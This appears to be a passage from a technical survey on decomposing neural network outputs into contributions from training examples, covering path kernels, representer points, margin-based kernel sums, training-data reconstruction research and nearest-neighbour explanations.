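Courtois and colleagues proved a bound on the error of using one query gradient per step. By Taylor's theorem, the gradient at the start of a step predicts the change in output with an error of at most a constant times the squared length of the step. The length of a step is proportional to its learning rate εₛ, so the errors over a whole run add up to at most a constant times

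Σₛ εₛ²

The proof requires the network to be twice continuously differentiable in its weights, which rules out ReLU activations. It also requires the loss gradient to change at a bounded rate.

The toy model behaves as the bound suggests. Replacing its two steps of size 0.1 with four of size 0.05 halves the sum of squared step sizes from 0.02 to 0.01, and the unexplained part of the output falls from 0.038 to 0.018.

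The bound is less reassuring for a long run. In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so the sum of squares is 1. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the same number of steps would give a millionth. The unknown constant depends on how sharply the network's output curves as the weights change, so the bound describes how fast the error shrinks but gives little indication of its size in a given run.

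### The exact path kernel

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* removes the error by treating the two gradients differently. An optimiser computes the training gradients once, at the start of a step, and then moves the weights in a straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the query's output over that step is exactly

−ε Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) · ḡₛ(x) · ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ)

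where ḡₛ(x) is the average of the query's output gradient along the line from wₛ to wₛ₊₁. Only the query's gradient needs averaging, because the training gradients at wₛ are the ones that actually moved the weights. Adding these changes over all the steps, and then adding the initial model's output, gives the final output with no remainder, however large the steps were.

To compute the sum, one needs a saved copy of the weights from every step. The algorithm goes through the steps in order:

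1. Load the weights wₛ and compute the output gradient and loss derivative of every training example.
2. Place a number of evenly spaced points on the line from wₛ to wₛ₊₁, compute the query's output gradient at each of them, and average the results.
3. Take the inner product of this average with each training gradient, and multiply it by the example's loss derivative and by −ε.
4. Add the result to the example's running total.

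The paper first tested the algorithm on artificial data with 100 dimensions. The data formed three clusters of 1,000 points, which differed only in the first two coordinates of their centres, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer learned to tell them apart by full-batch gradient descent. With 100 integration points per step, the sum reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision, the limit set by rounding in the computer's arithmetic. (A ReLU network has no gradient at weights where a neuron is just switching on or off. But its output is continuous there, so the integral still works unless the path runs along such a boundary.)

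In the same experiments, some training points, mostly near the boundaries between classes, counted slightly more than others of their class. The paper attributes this to the last part of training, when only the points the network still gets wrong have much effect on its weights.

The next test used a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, again with full-batch training. The paper plotted the sum's predictions against the network's for 1, 10 and 200 integration points per step. A single point corresponds to the earlier formula with one query gradient per step. The paper found that a close match depends heavily on computing the integral accurately. For networks trained with ordinary step sizes, an unexplained remainder may therefore come from the method of adding up rather than from a gap in the theory. Comparing the total with the network's actual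 output is an easy way to check.

The method also works with mini-batches and changing learning rates, and with other first-order optimisers, whose updates combine gradients from the current and earlier steps. The paper leaves optimisers that use second derivatives as an open problem.

Because the formula treats the query and the training examples differently, it is no longer symmetric between its two inputs. The paper restores symmetry only by labelling each input as a training or test point, so an image in the training set has one gradient as a training example and another as a query. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, later developed the approach into a representation by bilinear maps, which are linear in each of the two gradients but need not be symmetric. Bell also found that a relatively small number of directions accounted for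 95% of the variation in the gradients on MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs.

The same exact total can be divided among the training examples in more than one way, because each example's share depends on the path the weights take within a step. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence* notes that the straight line is not the only valid path, and that the weights could equally well change one at a time. In the toy model, changing u first and then v₁ and v₂ in every step gives A 0.418 and B 0.238. Changing v₁ and v₂ first gives 0.436 and 0.220, and the straight line gives 0.427 and 0.229. All three pairs add up to 0.656. The straight line is the natural choice because it favours no weight over another, and the differences between paths shrink as the steps become smaller.

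### Linearising one step at a time

Averaging the query's gradient takes a lot of compute because it multiplies the number of query gradients by the number of integration points. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, measured how well one query gradient per step works. They call the result a telescoping model because it writes the final output as the initial output plus the change at each step, with each change replaced by its linear approximation.

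For comparison, they also linearised the network only once, at its initial weights, and used that approximation for the whole distance to the final weights. In the toy model this would give a change of 0.581. (The figure differs from the 0.550 for the frozen kernel because it uses the weights that training really reached.)

Their test network had three layers, ReLU activations and a width of 200. They trained it to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s on 1,000 images with squared loss, using stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. They then averaged the absolute error of the approximation over 1,000 test images. At small learning rates, the telescoping model's error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of linearising once. AdamW needed lower learning rates than stochastic gradient descent for the approximation to be as accurate, because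 it takes larger steps.

However, lowering the learning rate to keep the approximation accurate can change the training run one wanted to explain. In a later experiment, Jeffares and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. They had to use a lower learning rate than the original experiment to keep the approximation accurate, and the grokking then looked less extreme.

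Whether a frozen kernel is accurate enough depends on how much the gradients change. Jeffares and colleagues trained a larger image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured, from different points in training, how much its gradients changed over the next pass through the data. The gradients became more stable as training went on, although some kept changing. When they first trained the network to read house numbers, the gradients in its hidden and final layers settled earlier, but those in its normalisation layers changed more. Freezing the kernel is therefore less risky late in training or during fine-tuning, but it can still be inaccurate.

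#### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

With squared loss, each update is linear in the errors, and each error is a label minus an output. The outputs in turn depend on earlier labels. By substituting the updates into one another, Jeffares and colleagues wrote the telescoping model's prediction as

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ + c(x)

where yᵢ is the label of example i, the weight sᵢ(x) comes from the tangent kernels along the training path, and c(x) depends on those kernels and on the initial model's outputs.

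For the toy model after two steps, this gives

0.402 × (label of A) + 0.220 × (label of B) + 0.598

With labels 2 and 1, the terms are 0.805 for A, 0.220 for B and 0.598 for the initial model, which add up to about 1.62. The contributions give the same total by adding 0.400 for A and 0.218 for B to the initial output of 1. The two breakdowns differ because an error contains both the label and the network's current output. The contributions keep the full initial output and credit each example with the corrections it made. In the label version, training gradually replaces the initial output with a mixture of labels, so the initial model's share falls to 0.598 and A's label gets much more credit.

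Neither version shows what would happen if a label were different, because changing A's label would change the path the network's parameters take during training, and therefore the kernels used to compute the weights sᵢ(x).

Jeffares and colleagues used the label weights to measure the complexity of what a network has learned. The squared weights add up to a small number when a prediction averages many labels evenly, and to a large one when it relies heavily on a few. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. As expected, the measure kept rising for predictions on the training images, but for test images it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data perfectly. The larger networks fit the training data in a more complex way but make smoother predictions elsewhere, which offers an explanation for "double descent", in which test error rises as networks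 grow and then falls again.

The telescoping sum also has the same form as the prediction of gradient-boosted trees, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Only the kernel differs. In a boosted model, a training example affects a query at a given tree only if both fall in the same leaf, and a query's similarities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The tangent kernel has no such limits. Jeffares and colleagues tested both kinds of model on sets of house-price data with a growing share of unusual inputs. The network's error grew faster than that of the trees, and its kernel values became more extreme than they had been on the training data. A query unlike anything in the training set can therefore receive very large contributions, so a large contribution doesn't show that a training example is relevant to the query.

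### Linear layers as attention over their training inputs

The dual form of Irie and colleagues explains one linear layer at a time. For each layer, the sum of past inputs and error signals is exact without small steps or integration. They describe this sum as a form of attention, a central operation in transformers. Attention compares a query vector with stored keys to get weights, then uses those weights to combine stored values. Here the query is the layer's current input, the keys are the inputs it received during training, and the values are the error signals. Each weight is the inner product of the query and a key. Unlike in a standard transformer, the weights need not be positive or add up to 1.

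Being exact in each layer is not the same as having one exact contribution per example. In the toy model, v₁ and v₂ form one linear layer, which turns the query into a single hidden number, and u forms another, which multiplies that number. After training the hidden number is 1.385. It consists of 1 from the initial weights, 0.187 from A and 0.198 from B. The last layer then splits the output of 1.656 as follows:

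| Source | Share of the output in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Initial value of u | 1.385 |
| A | 0.259 |
| B | 0.012 |

In the last-layer sum, B seems to have done almost nothing, because it acted mainly through v₂, in the earlier layer. That sum uses the hidden number as given, so it includes this effect in the term for the initial value of u. The sum in gradient space gives B 0.229 because it includes changes in both layers.

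#### Experiments with images and text

Irie and colleagues recorded every input to every linear layer while training small networks. One of these had two hidden layers of 800 neurons and learned to classify MNIST digits in 3,000 steps of 128 images each. It reached 97% accuracy on the test set. For each test image they added up the attention weights by the class of the training images, and checked whether the class with the largest total matched the network's answer:

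| Layer | Matches the answer when the network is right | Matches the answer when the network is wrong | Matches the true class when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

Guessing would match about 10% of the time. The totals therefore follow the network's answers, even wrong ones, and most closely in the last layer. Individual training images are a poorer guide to the network's answer. For a handwritten 6, some of the highest weights went to images of 0, although the total for 6 was the largest.

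These results cover only the attention weights, not the error signals, which can be tiny even for an image with a high weight. When Irie and colleagues multiplied the weights by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent pattern, presumably because using only the size discards the signs. Their experiments thus give much stronger support for the similarity half of the sum than for each example's full contribution.

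They then trained one network on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with the same ten outputs for both. For a picture of an ankle boot, which is class 9 of the clothing set, the first layer gave the most weight to other boots. In the last layer, the three training images with the highest weights included digits, one of them a 9. The later layers compared images partly by the output they required.

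Another network learned the digits first and then the clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case it misread a clear 1 as a 3, and the last layer's attention went mostly to pictures of dresses, which are class 3 of the clothing set. The digit terms were still in the sum, but the later clothing terms interfered with them. Leaving out all the clothing terms would restore the earlier accuracy, because it would return every layer to its weights before the clothing training.

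For text, Irie and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one word or character at a time, on about two million words of Wikipedia and on *Aesop's Fables*. One query was the word "principal" in "Her principal role", which began a sentence in an article about a warship. The three training passages with the highest weights were also about warships and had a similar word, such as "main" or "secondary", in the same position. A passage about the singer Nina Simone with the same sentence structure ("Her first hit song") was not among them. In the fables, a wolf running away "as fast as his legs would carry him" matched other passages about doing something quickly. These are individual examples without a score for the whole test set, so they don't show how often the method finds such matches.

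The recording has to take place during training, so the method cannot explain a finished model unless someone can repeat the training run exactly.

### Random batches and expected outputs

With mini-batches, an exact sum describes one particular run. Guo and colleagues ask instead what the output would be on average over all the random choices of batches. For stochastic gradient descent with N training examples and a loss averaged over each batch, they proved that the expected output after k steps is

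E[f(x; wₖ)] = f(x; w₀) − E[ ∫₀ᵏᵋ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K(x, xᵢ; Z(t)) dt ] + O(ε)

Here E is the average over runs, Z(t) is a random path through weight space, and O(ε) is a remainder no larger than a constant times the learning rate.

The proof replaces the separate steps with the continuous path Z, which drifts in the direction of full-batch gradient descent and jitters at random with the same pattern of variation as the batches. The drift produces the sum over training examples. The jitter pushes the output up as often as down, so these changes average to zero. The remaining terms come from the jitter's effect on a curved function and from the difference between the path and the real steps, and both are proportional to the learning rate.

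The formula holds for ordinary step sizes, but only for the output averaged over training runs. In a single run the jitter does not cancel. Its effect on the output is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, and it is larger than the remainder when the learning rate is small. A developer can use the expected output to learn what a dataset tends to teach a network, but explaining an answer from one released model requires the record of that model's training run.

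The result also assumes that the network and the loss are smooth functions of the weights. ReLU networks are smooth only within regions where the same neurons stay active, and training can cross the boundaries between these regions many times. Guo and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Momentum and weight decay

Plain gradient descent uses each gradient once. With momentum, the optimiser moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, in which each gradient's contribution is multiplied by a factor β at every step. If β is 0.9, a gradient has 10% of its total effect on the weights in the step that computes it and about 65% within ten steps. Training stops before the last gradients have had their full effect.

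Each update is still a sum over examples, now including examples from earlier batches, so one can still write the output as a sum of contributions. The similarity, however, compares gradients from different times. When a gradient from step k acts at a later step t, its effect on the query depends on

∇f(x; wₜ) · ∇f(xᵢ; wₖ)

Jeffares and colleagues point out that this inner product can have the opposite sign from the one at step k. An example that raised the query's output at step k may therefore lower it a few steps later through momentum alone. Guo and colleagues derive the matching formula for expected outputs, in which an example's effect fades as e^(−μ(t−s)), where s is the time of its gradient, t is the later time, and μ = (1 − β)/ε.

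Weight decay raises a question of bookkeeping. Domingos put the whole of its effect into b, as a correction that belongs to no training example. But the weights that decay pulls towards zero are themselves made of initial weights and example gradients, and one can charge the decay to each of these. With a constant learning rate ε, decay strength λ and total loss gradient gₖ at step k (counting from 1), Jeffares and colleagues write the weights after t steps as

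wₜ = (1 − λε)ᵗ w₀ − ε Σₖ (1 − λε)ᵗ⁻ᵏ gₖ

Each example's addition to the weights now shrinks as training continues. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, about 37% of an addition remains after 10,000 steps. Counting only what remains makes early examples look less important. Domingos's version gives the same output but keeps their original contributions and puts the decay in a separate term.

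### Why Adam's split is partly a convention

Adam combines momentum with a separate rescaling for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Weights with large recent gradients therefore move less than they would under plain gradient descent, and weights with small ones move more. If φⱼ is the divisor for weight j, the similarity of a query and a training example, leaving momentum aside, becomes

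Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ) (∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ) / φⱼ

Guo and colleagues prove a formula of this kind for the expected output under RMSprop, which uses Adam's rescaling without its momentum, and extend it to Adam. For RMSprop, they assume that the number of steps the running average covers is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The smoothness requirement applies here too.

If we take the divisors as given, each update is still a sum over examples, and the exact method still works. But each divisor depends on the combined gradients of all the examples, so each example also affects the other examples' terms.

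Adam's first step shows this most clearly. The divisor is then the size of the current gradient (apart from a tiny constant), so a weight moves by ε whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose a batch contains two examples, whose loss gradients for one weight are −3 and −1. The total is −4, the divisor is 4 and the weight rises by ε. With the divisor held fixed at 4, the examples receive 0.75ε and 0.25ε, even though either alone would have raised the weight by ε.

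One could also add the examples to the batch one at a time, recompute the step after each, and average the effect of each example over all possible orders. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. It gives these two examples equal credit. The rules differ even more when the gradients have opposite signs:

| Loss gradients of the two examples | Movement of the weight | Credit with the divisor fixed | Shapley value |
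|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | ε | 0.75ε and 0.25ε | 0.5ε and 0.5ε |
| −3 and 2 | ε | 3ε and −2ε | 1.5ε and −0.5ε |

Both rules account for the whole movement, and nothing in the training run favors one over the other. Fixing the divisor takes much less computation and keeps each term proportional to the example's own gradient, so it is the practical choice. But the contributions depend on the choice of rule as well as on training, so a small difference between two examples under Adam may not mean much.

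Gradient clipping, which shortens a batch's gradient whenever it exceeds a set length, causes the same ambiguity, because the amount of shortening depends on the whole batch. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their average and spread within the batch, makes the division harder still, because even the loss on a single example depends on the other examples in the batch.

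## Sums that need only the final weights

Sums over the training path need the weights from every step, but most people have only the finished network and perhaps its training data. Since many training runs can end at the same weights, a sum that uses only the final weights needs an extra assumption. The usual assumption is that the weights, or at least their direction, have stopped changing. The weights then satisfy an equation that has a term for each training example and doesn't depend on the training path. Without this assumption, exact sums cover less. For example, the sum in *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (Shilton, Rana and colleagues, 2024) covers the change from a single training step.

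### Weight decay at a stationary point

With weight decay of strength λ, training comes to rest at a stationary point, where the gradients of the loss and of the penalty cancel and full-batch gradient descent no longer moves the weights:

Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w) + λw = 0

Rearranging gives

w = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w)

All the gradients are taken at the final weights, and the initial weights don't appear in the sum. The decay pulls every weight towards zero, and the examples' loss gradients balance that pull. The network therefore can't fit all its labels exactly, because the loss derivatives would then be zero and so would the weights. If the decay is weak and the network is flexible enough, the remaining errors are tiny, and dividing by λ scales up both these errors and any inaccuracy in finding the stationary point.

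The strength of the decay affects the size of the contributions. Take the earlier linear model with one weight and two conflicting examples (input 1 with label 3, and input 2 with label 2). For the query x = 1, the stationary point gives:

| Decay strength λ | Contribution of the first example | Contribution of the second example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | −0.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 16.27 | −14.90 | 1.37 |

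Ten units of training without decay gave almost the same contributions as λ = 0.1 does here (16.28 and −14.88).

### Representer points

A deep network's output is not linear in all its weights, but it usually is linear in those of the last layer. Write the output as f(x) = u · h(x), where u holds the last layer's weights and h(x) is the embedding, the vector of activations that enters that layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, applied the stationary condition to this layer alone. The loss gradient with respect to u is ℓ′ᵢ h(xᵢ), so

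f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x), with aᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/λ

This sum is an ordinary kernel machine, with the same coefficients for every query. If there are several classes, each training example has one coefficient per class. Only the last layer has to be regularised and at a stationary point of the training loss, and Yeh and colleagues fine-tune it with a more precise optimiser after normal training. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) remarks that the method could therefore be considered part of the model's design rather than an explanation added afterwards.

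Many networks have no weight decay on the last layer. For these, Yeh and colleagues keep the embeddings and train a new last layer, with decay, to reproduce the network's own output probabilities. A training example's coefficient for a class is then proportional to the original probability minus the new one, and the labels no longer appear in it. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the new layer's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. Fitting the layer took about 7 seconds, and scoring every training image for one query took about 0.1 seconds.

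Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients could find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then checked the images in order of coefficient size. They found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher test accuracy. But the model was a logistic regression, and the ranking used only the coefficients, so the test gives little evidence about the sum for a particular query in a deep network.

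In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues did examine single queries. A network trained to recognise animals misclassified 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. In all 12 cases, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each contained an antelope but was labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when another large animal was present. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining without the four images. It also explains only why antelope scored low, not why deer scored highest.

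The recurrence of the same four images also fits a common criticism of representer points, that they explain the class more than the individual query. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024) report this criticism in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*.

### Generalised representers

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, studied all explanations of the form aᵢK(xᵢ, x), a coefficient that belongs to the training example times its similarity to the query. They proved that an explanation has this form, with a valid kernel, exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

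- The effect of an example changes continuously with the query.
- An example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- If one example has no effect on another, the other has none on it, provided that both affect their own predictions.
- Around any loop of examples, the product of the effects is the same in both directions.
- The table of effects between any set of examples has a determinant of at least zero.

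Contributions summed along a training path can break these axioms. Suppose an example's loss derivative is −1 for one unit of time and +1 for the next, while its tangent kernel with itself stays at 1. Its total contribution to its own output is zero. If its kernel with a query is 1 and then 3, its contribution to the query is 1 − 3 = −2, which breaks the axiom about self-effects. The axioms therefore describe a convenient form of explanation that an accurate record of training need not follow. Tsai and colleagues treat sums over several checkpoints as an extension with a different kernel at each checkpoint.

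They also compared ways of choosing the coefficients and the kernel. For each query, they removed the training examples with the most negative terms, up to a tenth of the data, then retrained and measured how much the query's score rose. The networks were small image classifiers with two classes:

| Similarity | Coefficients | Rise, MNIST | Rise, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel at the final weights | Fitted to imitate the network | 1.88 | 2.27 |
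| Tangent kernel at the final weights | Loss derivatives at the end | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Tangent kernel at the final weights | Loss derivatives added up over training | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Embedding at the last layer | Loss derivatives added up over training | 3.44 | 2.26 |
| None (random removal) | None | −0.50 | 0.14 |

The final weights gave a good measure of similarity, but the best coefficients required a record of training. Tsai and colleagues suggest that this may be because loss gradients are less informative once training has converged. However, the test measures influence rather than contribution.

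### Extending the sum to every layer

For some networks, the stationary condition on all the weights also gives a sum for the output. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ. Without biases (constants added to a layer's result), a fully connected or convolutional ReLU network is homogeneous, and L is the number of layers. Differentiating f(x; cw) = cᴸ f(x; w) with respect to c and then setting c to 1 gives Euler's theorem:

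w · ∇f(x; w) = L · f(x; w)

Replacing w on the left with the sum from the stationary condition gives

f(x; w) = −(1/(λL)) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ; w)

This is a kernel machine that uses the tangent kernel at the final weights, has the same coefficients for every query, and has no term for the initial model.

The earlier toy model f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) is homogeneous of order 2. Let example A have input (1, 0) and label 3, and example B input (0, 1) and label 4. With half the squared error and λ = 1, there is a stationary point at u = 2, v₁ = 1.2 and v₂ = 1.6. The outputs on A and B are 2.4 and 3.2, so the errors are −0.6 and −0.8. The output on the query (1, 1) is 5.6, which one can split in several ways:

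| Weights used for the sum | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (u) | 2.016 | 3.584 | 5.6 |
| First layer (v₁ and v₂) | 2.400 | 3.200 | 5.6 |
| Both layers | 2.208 | 3.392 | 5.6 |

The output is homogeneous of degree 1 in each layer's weights, so Euler's theorem gives an exact sum for each layer, and the sum for the whole network is the average of these. All three sums equal 5.6, so the total can't be used to tell which one credits each example correctly.

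Most modern networks are not homogeneous. A bias in the first layer preserves homogeneity, but biases in later layers break it. If the output is v(ux + c) + d, doubling every weight and bias quadruples the first term but only doubles d. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break homogeneity, and they are standard in transformers and many image networks. The training method can break the other assumption. With a fixed learning rate, random mini-batches keep the weights moving. AdamW applies weight decay outside the loss, so the point where it settles satisfies a different equation.

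### Classifiers trained far past perfect accuracy

Classifiers can satisfy a similar equation even when trained without weight decay. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, the margin of an example is y · f(x; w), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), never reaches zero. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but their direction can still converge.

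The examples with the smallest margins determine that direction. The size of the loss derivative is about 0.0067 for a margin of 5 and 0.0000003 for a margin of 15. As the weights grow, the gaps between the margins widen, until almost all the updates come from the examples with the smallest margins. Because the weights never stop growing, these late updates eventually outweigh the initial weights and all earlier updates.

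Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that every direction the weights can approach in the limit satisfies, after suitable rescaling,

w = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w)

where each mᵢ is zero or positive, and is zero for any example whose margin is not the smallest. These are the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) for making the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. A network can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin. The proof covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, and small enough finite steps for smooth ones. It left open whether the direction settles or keeps circling, as it does for some artificial functions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it settles, under a mild condition that rules out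 endless oscillation.

Combining the equation with Euler's theorem gives

f(x; w) = (1/L) Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ; w)

Lyu and Li show that this is the solution of a support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates two classes with the widest possible margin and uses only the examples nearest the boundary. Its kernel is the tangent kernel at the limit, so building the equivalent machine requires training the network first. An example that moved the weights a lot early in training contributes exactly zero if it ended with a large margin, because the sum describes only the final state.

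Real training runs stop far from this limit. In a three-layer network, the length of the weight vector grows roughly as the cube root of the logarithm of training time, so doubling the length means raising the training time to the eighth power, for example from 1,000 units to 10²⁴. The initial weights and early updates can therefore matter throughout a practical run. However, Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins, adjusted for the growth of the weights, also settled in an image network with biases and skip connections, which the theory doesn't cover.

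### Recovering training images from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used the large-margin equation in reverse. They knew the weights and searched for the inputs xᵢ and multipliers mᵢ that would satisfy it. The search minimised the squared length of

w − Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; w)

with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the allowed range. An attacker does not know the number of training images, so they used twice as many candidates as there were images and gave half of them each label.

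In the main experiments, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons learned to separate 500 images into two classes, either animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 or odd and even digits from MNIST. It trained for a million full-batch steps and classified all its training images correctly. Its accuracy on new images was 77.6% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, while its 500 training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values.

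Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times from random noise, with different settings, and recovered dozens of training images with only slight noise. The good reconstructions came from images on the margin, as the theory predicts. But the runs produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise, and the researchers picked out the best by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker could not do. They also started the network's first layer from unusually small weights, which improved the results considerably. They could not fully explain why the search finds real training images when other sets of inputs might satisfy the equation equally well. Refael and colleagues later showed that such sets exist by constructing some.

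Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and showed that weight decay lets it work on networks trained from standard initial weights. This fits the stationary-point equation, in which decay removes the initial weights from the sum. Tansley and colleagues found that reconstructions of 100 data points improved as they widened the network.

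Larger training sets make the attack harder, since each new image adds unknowns but no equations. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that networks trained on fewer examples are more vulnerable, and that the theory behind the attack is still incomplete. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks had worked only with up to a few thousand training examples, and mostly on simple networks. *ImpMIA* uses the same equation for an easier task. It searches a pool of candidate images for those that best satisfy the equation and so probably belonged to the training set.

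### Kernel models fitted to imitate a network

If a network satisfies none of these equations, one can still fit a surrogate, a kernel machine that behaves like it. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of two inputs by the cosine between the trained network's output gradients for them, combined over all classes. They then trained a new linear model on these similarities, with one coefficient per class and training example. They used the original training labels as targets, not the network's outputs, so any agreement between the two models beyond the labels comes from the similarities.

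Equal accuracy would be weak evidence of agreement. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, fitted a similar model to pictures of the digits 1 and 7, using gradients from a network with random weights. The model was 99% accurate, the same as the network after training.

Engel and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class. Their main measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is based on how many pairs of test inputs both models rank in the same order. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. Without ties, this means the models ranked 85% to 94% of the pairs in the same order. They also measured how often the models made the same mistakes. For ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.75 out of 1.

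Using only last-layer embeddings to measure similarity lowered the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.63 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.52 for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. But for BERT the embeddings did better on shared mistakes, at 0.91 against 0.67, so which surrogate is better depends on the behaviour one wants to imitate.

Engel and colleagues also tested a network trained on images, a tenth of which had a yellow square and a false label. They flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. Almost every flag was correct when they measured similarity with gradients, but fewer than 2% were correct when they used last-layer embeddings. They suggest that the last layer removes most of the differences between images of the same class, which may also be why representer points tend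 to explain the class.

In Engel and colleagues' surrogates, the training images with the largest terms made up little of a prediction's total, so they warn that showing a user only the top few can mislead. The terms were spread this evenly partly because the surrogates used the cosine. The spread was less even when the surrogates kept the lengths of the gradients.

The full gradient similarities for ResNet18 took 389 hours to compute. Randomly compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers cut this to just over an hour and lowered the rank correlation only slightly, to 0.74. However, Engel and colleagues found that related surrogates fail to reproduce a network's behaviour on inputs altered to cause errors, and they caution that a surrogate may not reach its predictions in the same way as the network.

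### The network, its last layer or a substitute

The sums differ in what they explain, although each produces a list of training examples with signed terms:

| Sum | What it explains | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on all layers | The trained network | The network is homogeneous and its training has come to rest |
| Large margin | The limit that the trained network approaches | The network is homogeneous, classifies all its training data correctly and trains for a very long time |
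| Representer points with the original last layer | The last layer, with the embeddings taken as given | That layer had weight decay and has come to rest |
| Representer points with a refitted last layer | A new last layer on the original embeddings | The new layer reproduces the network's outputs |
| Kernel surrogate | A separate model | The two models behave alike on the inputs of interest |

Someone with the weights, the training data and the decay strength can test the stationary-point equation by computing both sides and comparing them. With a substitute model, they can only check how closely its outputs match the network's. Even a close match does not show that the network learned anything from the listed examples. Tsai and colleagues point out that the data used to fit the substitute need not be the data used to train the network, so one could express a prediction as a sum over pictures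 that were never used in the network's training.

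## Comparison with nearest-neighbour explanations

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples closest to the query. A doctor using an image classifier might see the five most similar scans in its training set, along with their diagnoses. Finding nearest neighbours takes much less computation than calculating contributions, and the two methods sometimes pick out the same examples. But closeness alone doesn't show whether or how an example affected the network's output.

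### Closeness in input space and in embedding space

The most direct method measures the distance between raw inputs, such as the pixel values of two images. This works well for neatly centred images of similar objects and badly for most photographs. In the class test by Hanawa and colleagues described earlier, the nearest training image belonged to the predicted class 93% of the time for a small network trained on MNIST digits, but 26% of the time for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Random choice would give about 10%. The distance doesn't depend on the network, so two networks that disagree about a query still have the same neighbours for it.

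Distance in embedding space depends on the network. To measure it, one runs the query and all the training examples through the network and compares their activations at a late layer, where much of the detail irrelevant to the task is gone. In the same test on CIFAR-10, using embedding distance raised the share from 26% to 75%.

Embeddings also take up far less space than gradients. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so storing one gradient for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 2 terabytes. Storing a 512-number embedding for each image takes about 100 megabytes. Sarvmaili and colleagues judged it impractical to explain this network's predictions on a single high-end graphics processor using gradients for all its weights, even if those gradients were computed only at the end of training.

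### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours from every layer of a trained network, both to make predictions and to explain them. Their method works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the activations at each layer.
2. Run the query through the network. At each layer, find the k training examples whose activations are closest to the query's, measured by the cosine.
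3. For each possible label, count the neighbours from all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a set of held-out examples and their true labels. The label's score is the share of held-out examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours.
5. Predict the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility.

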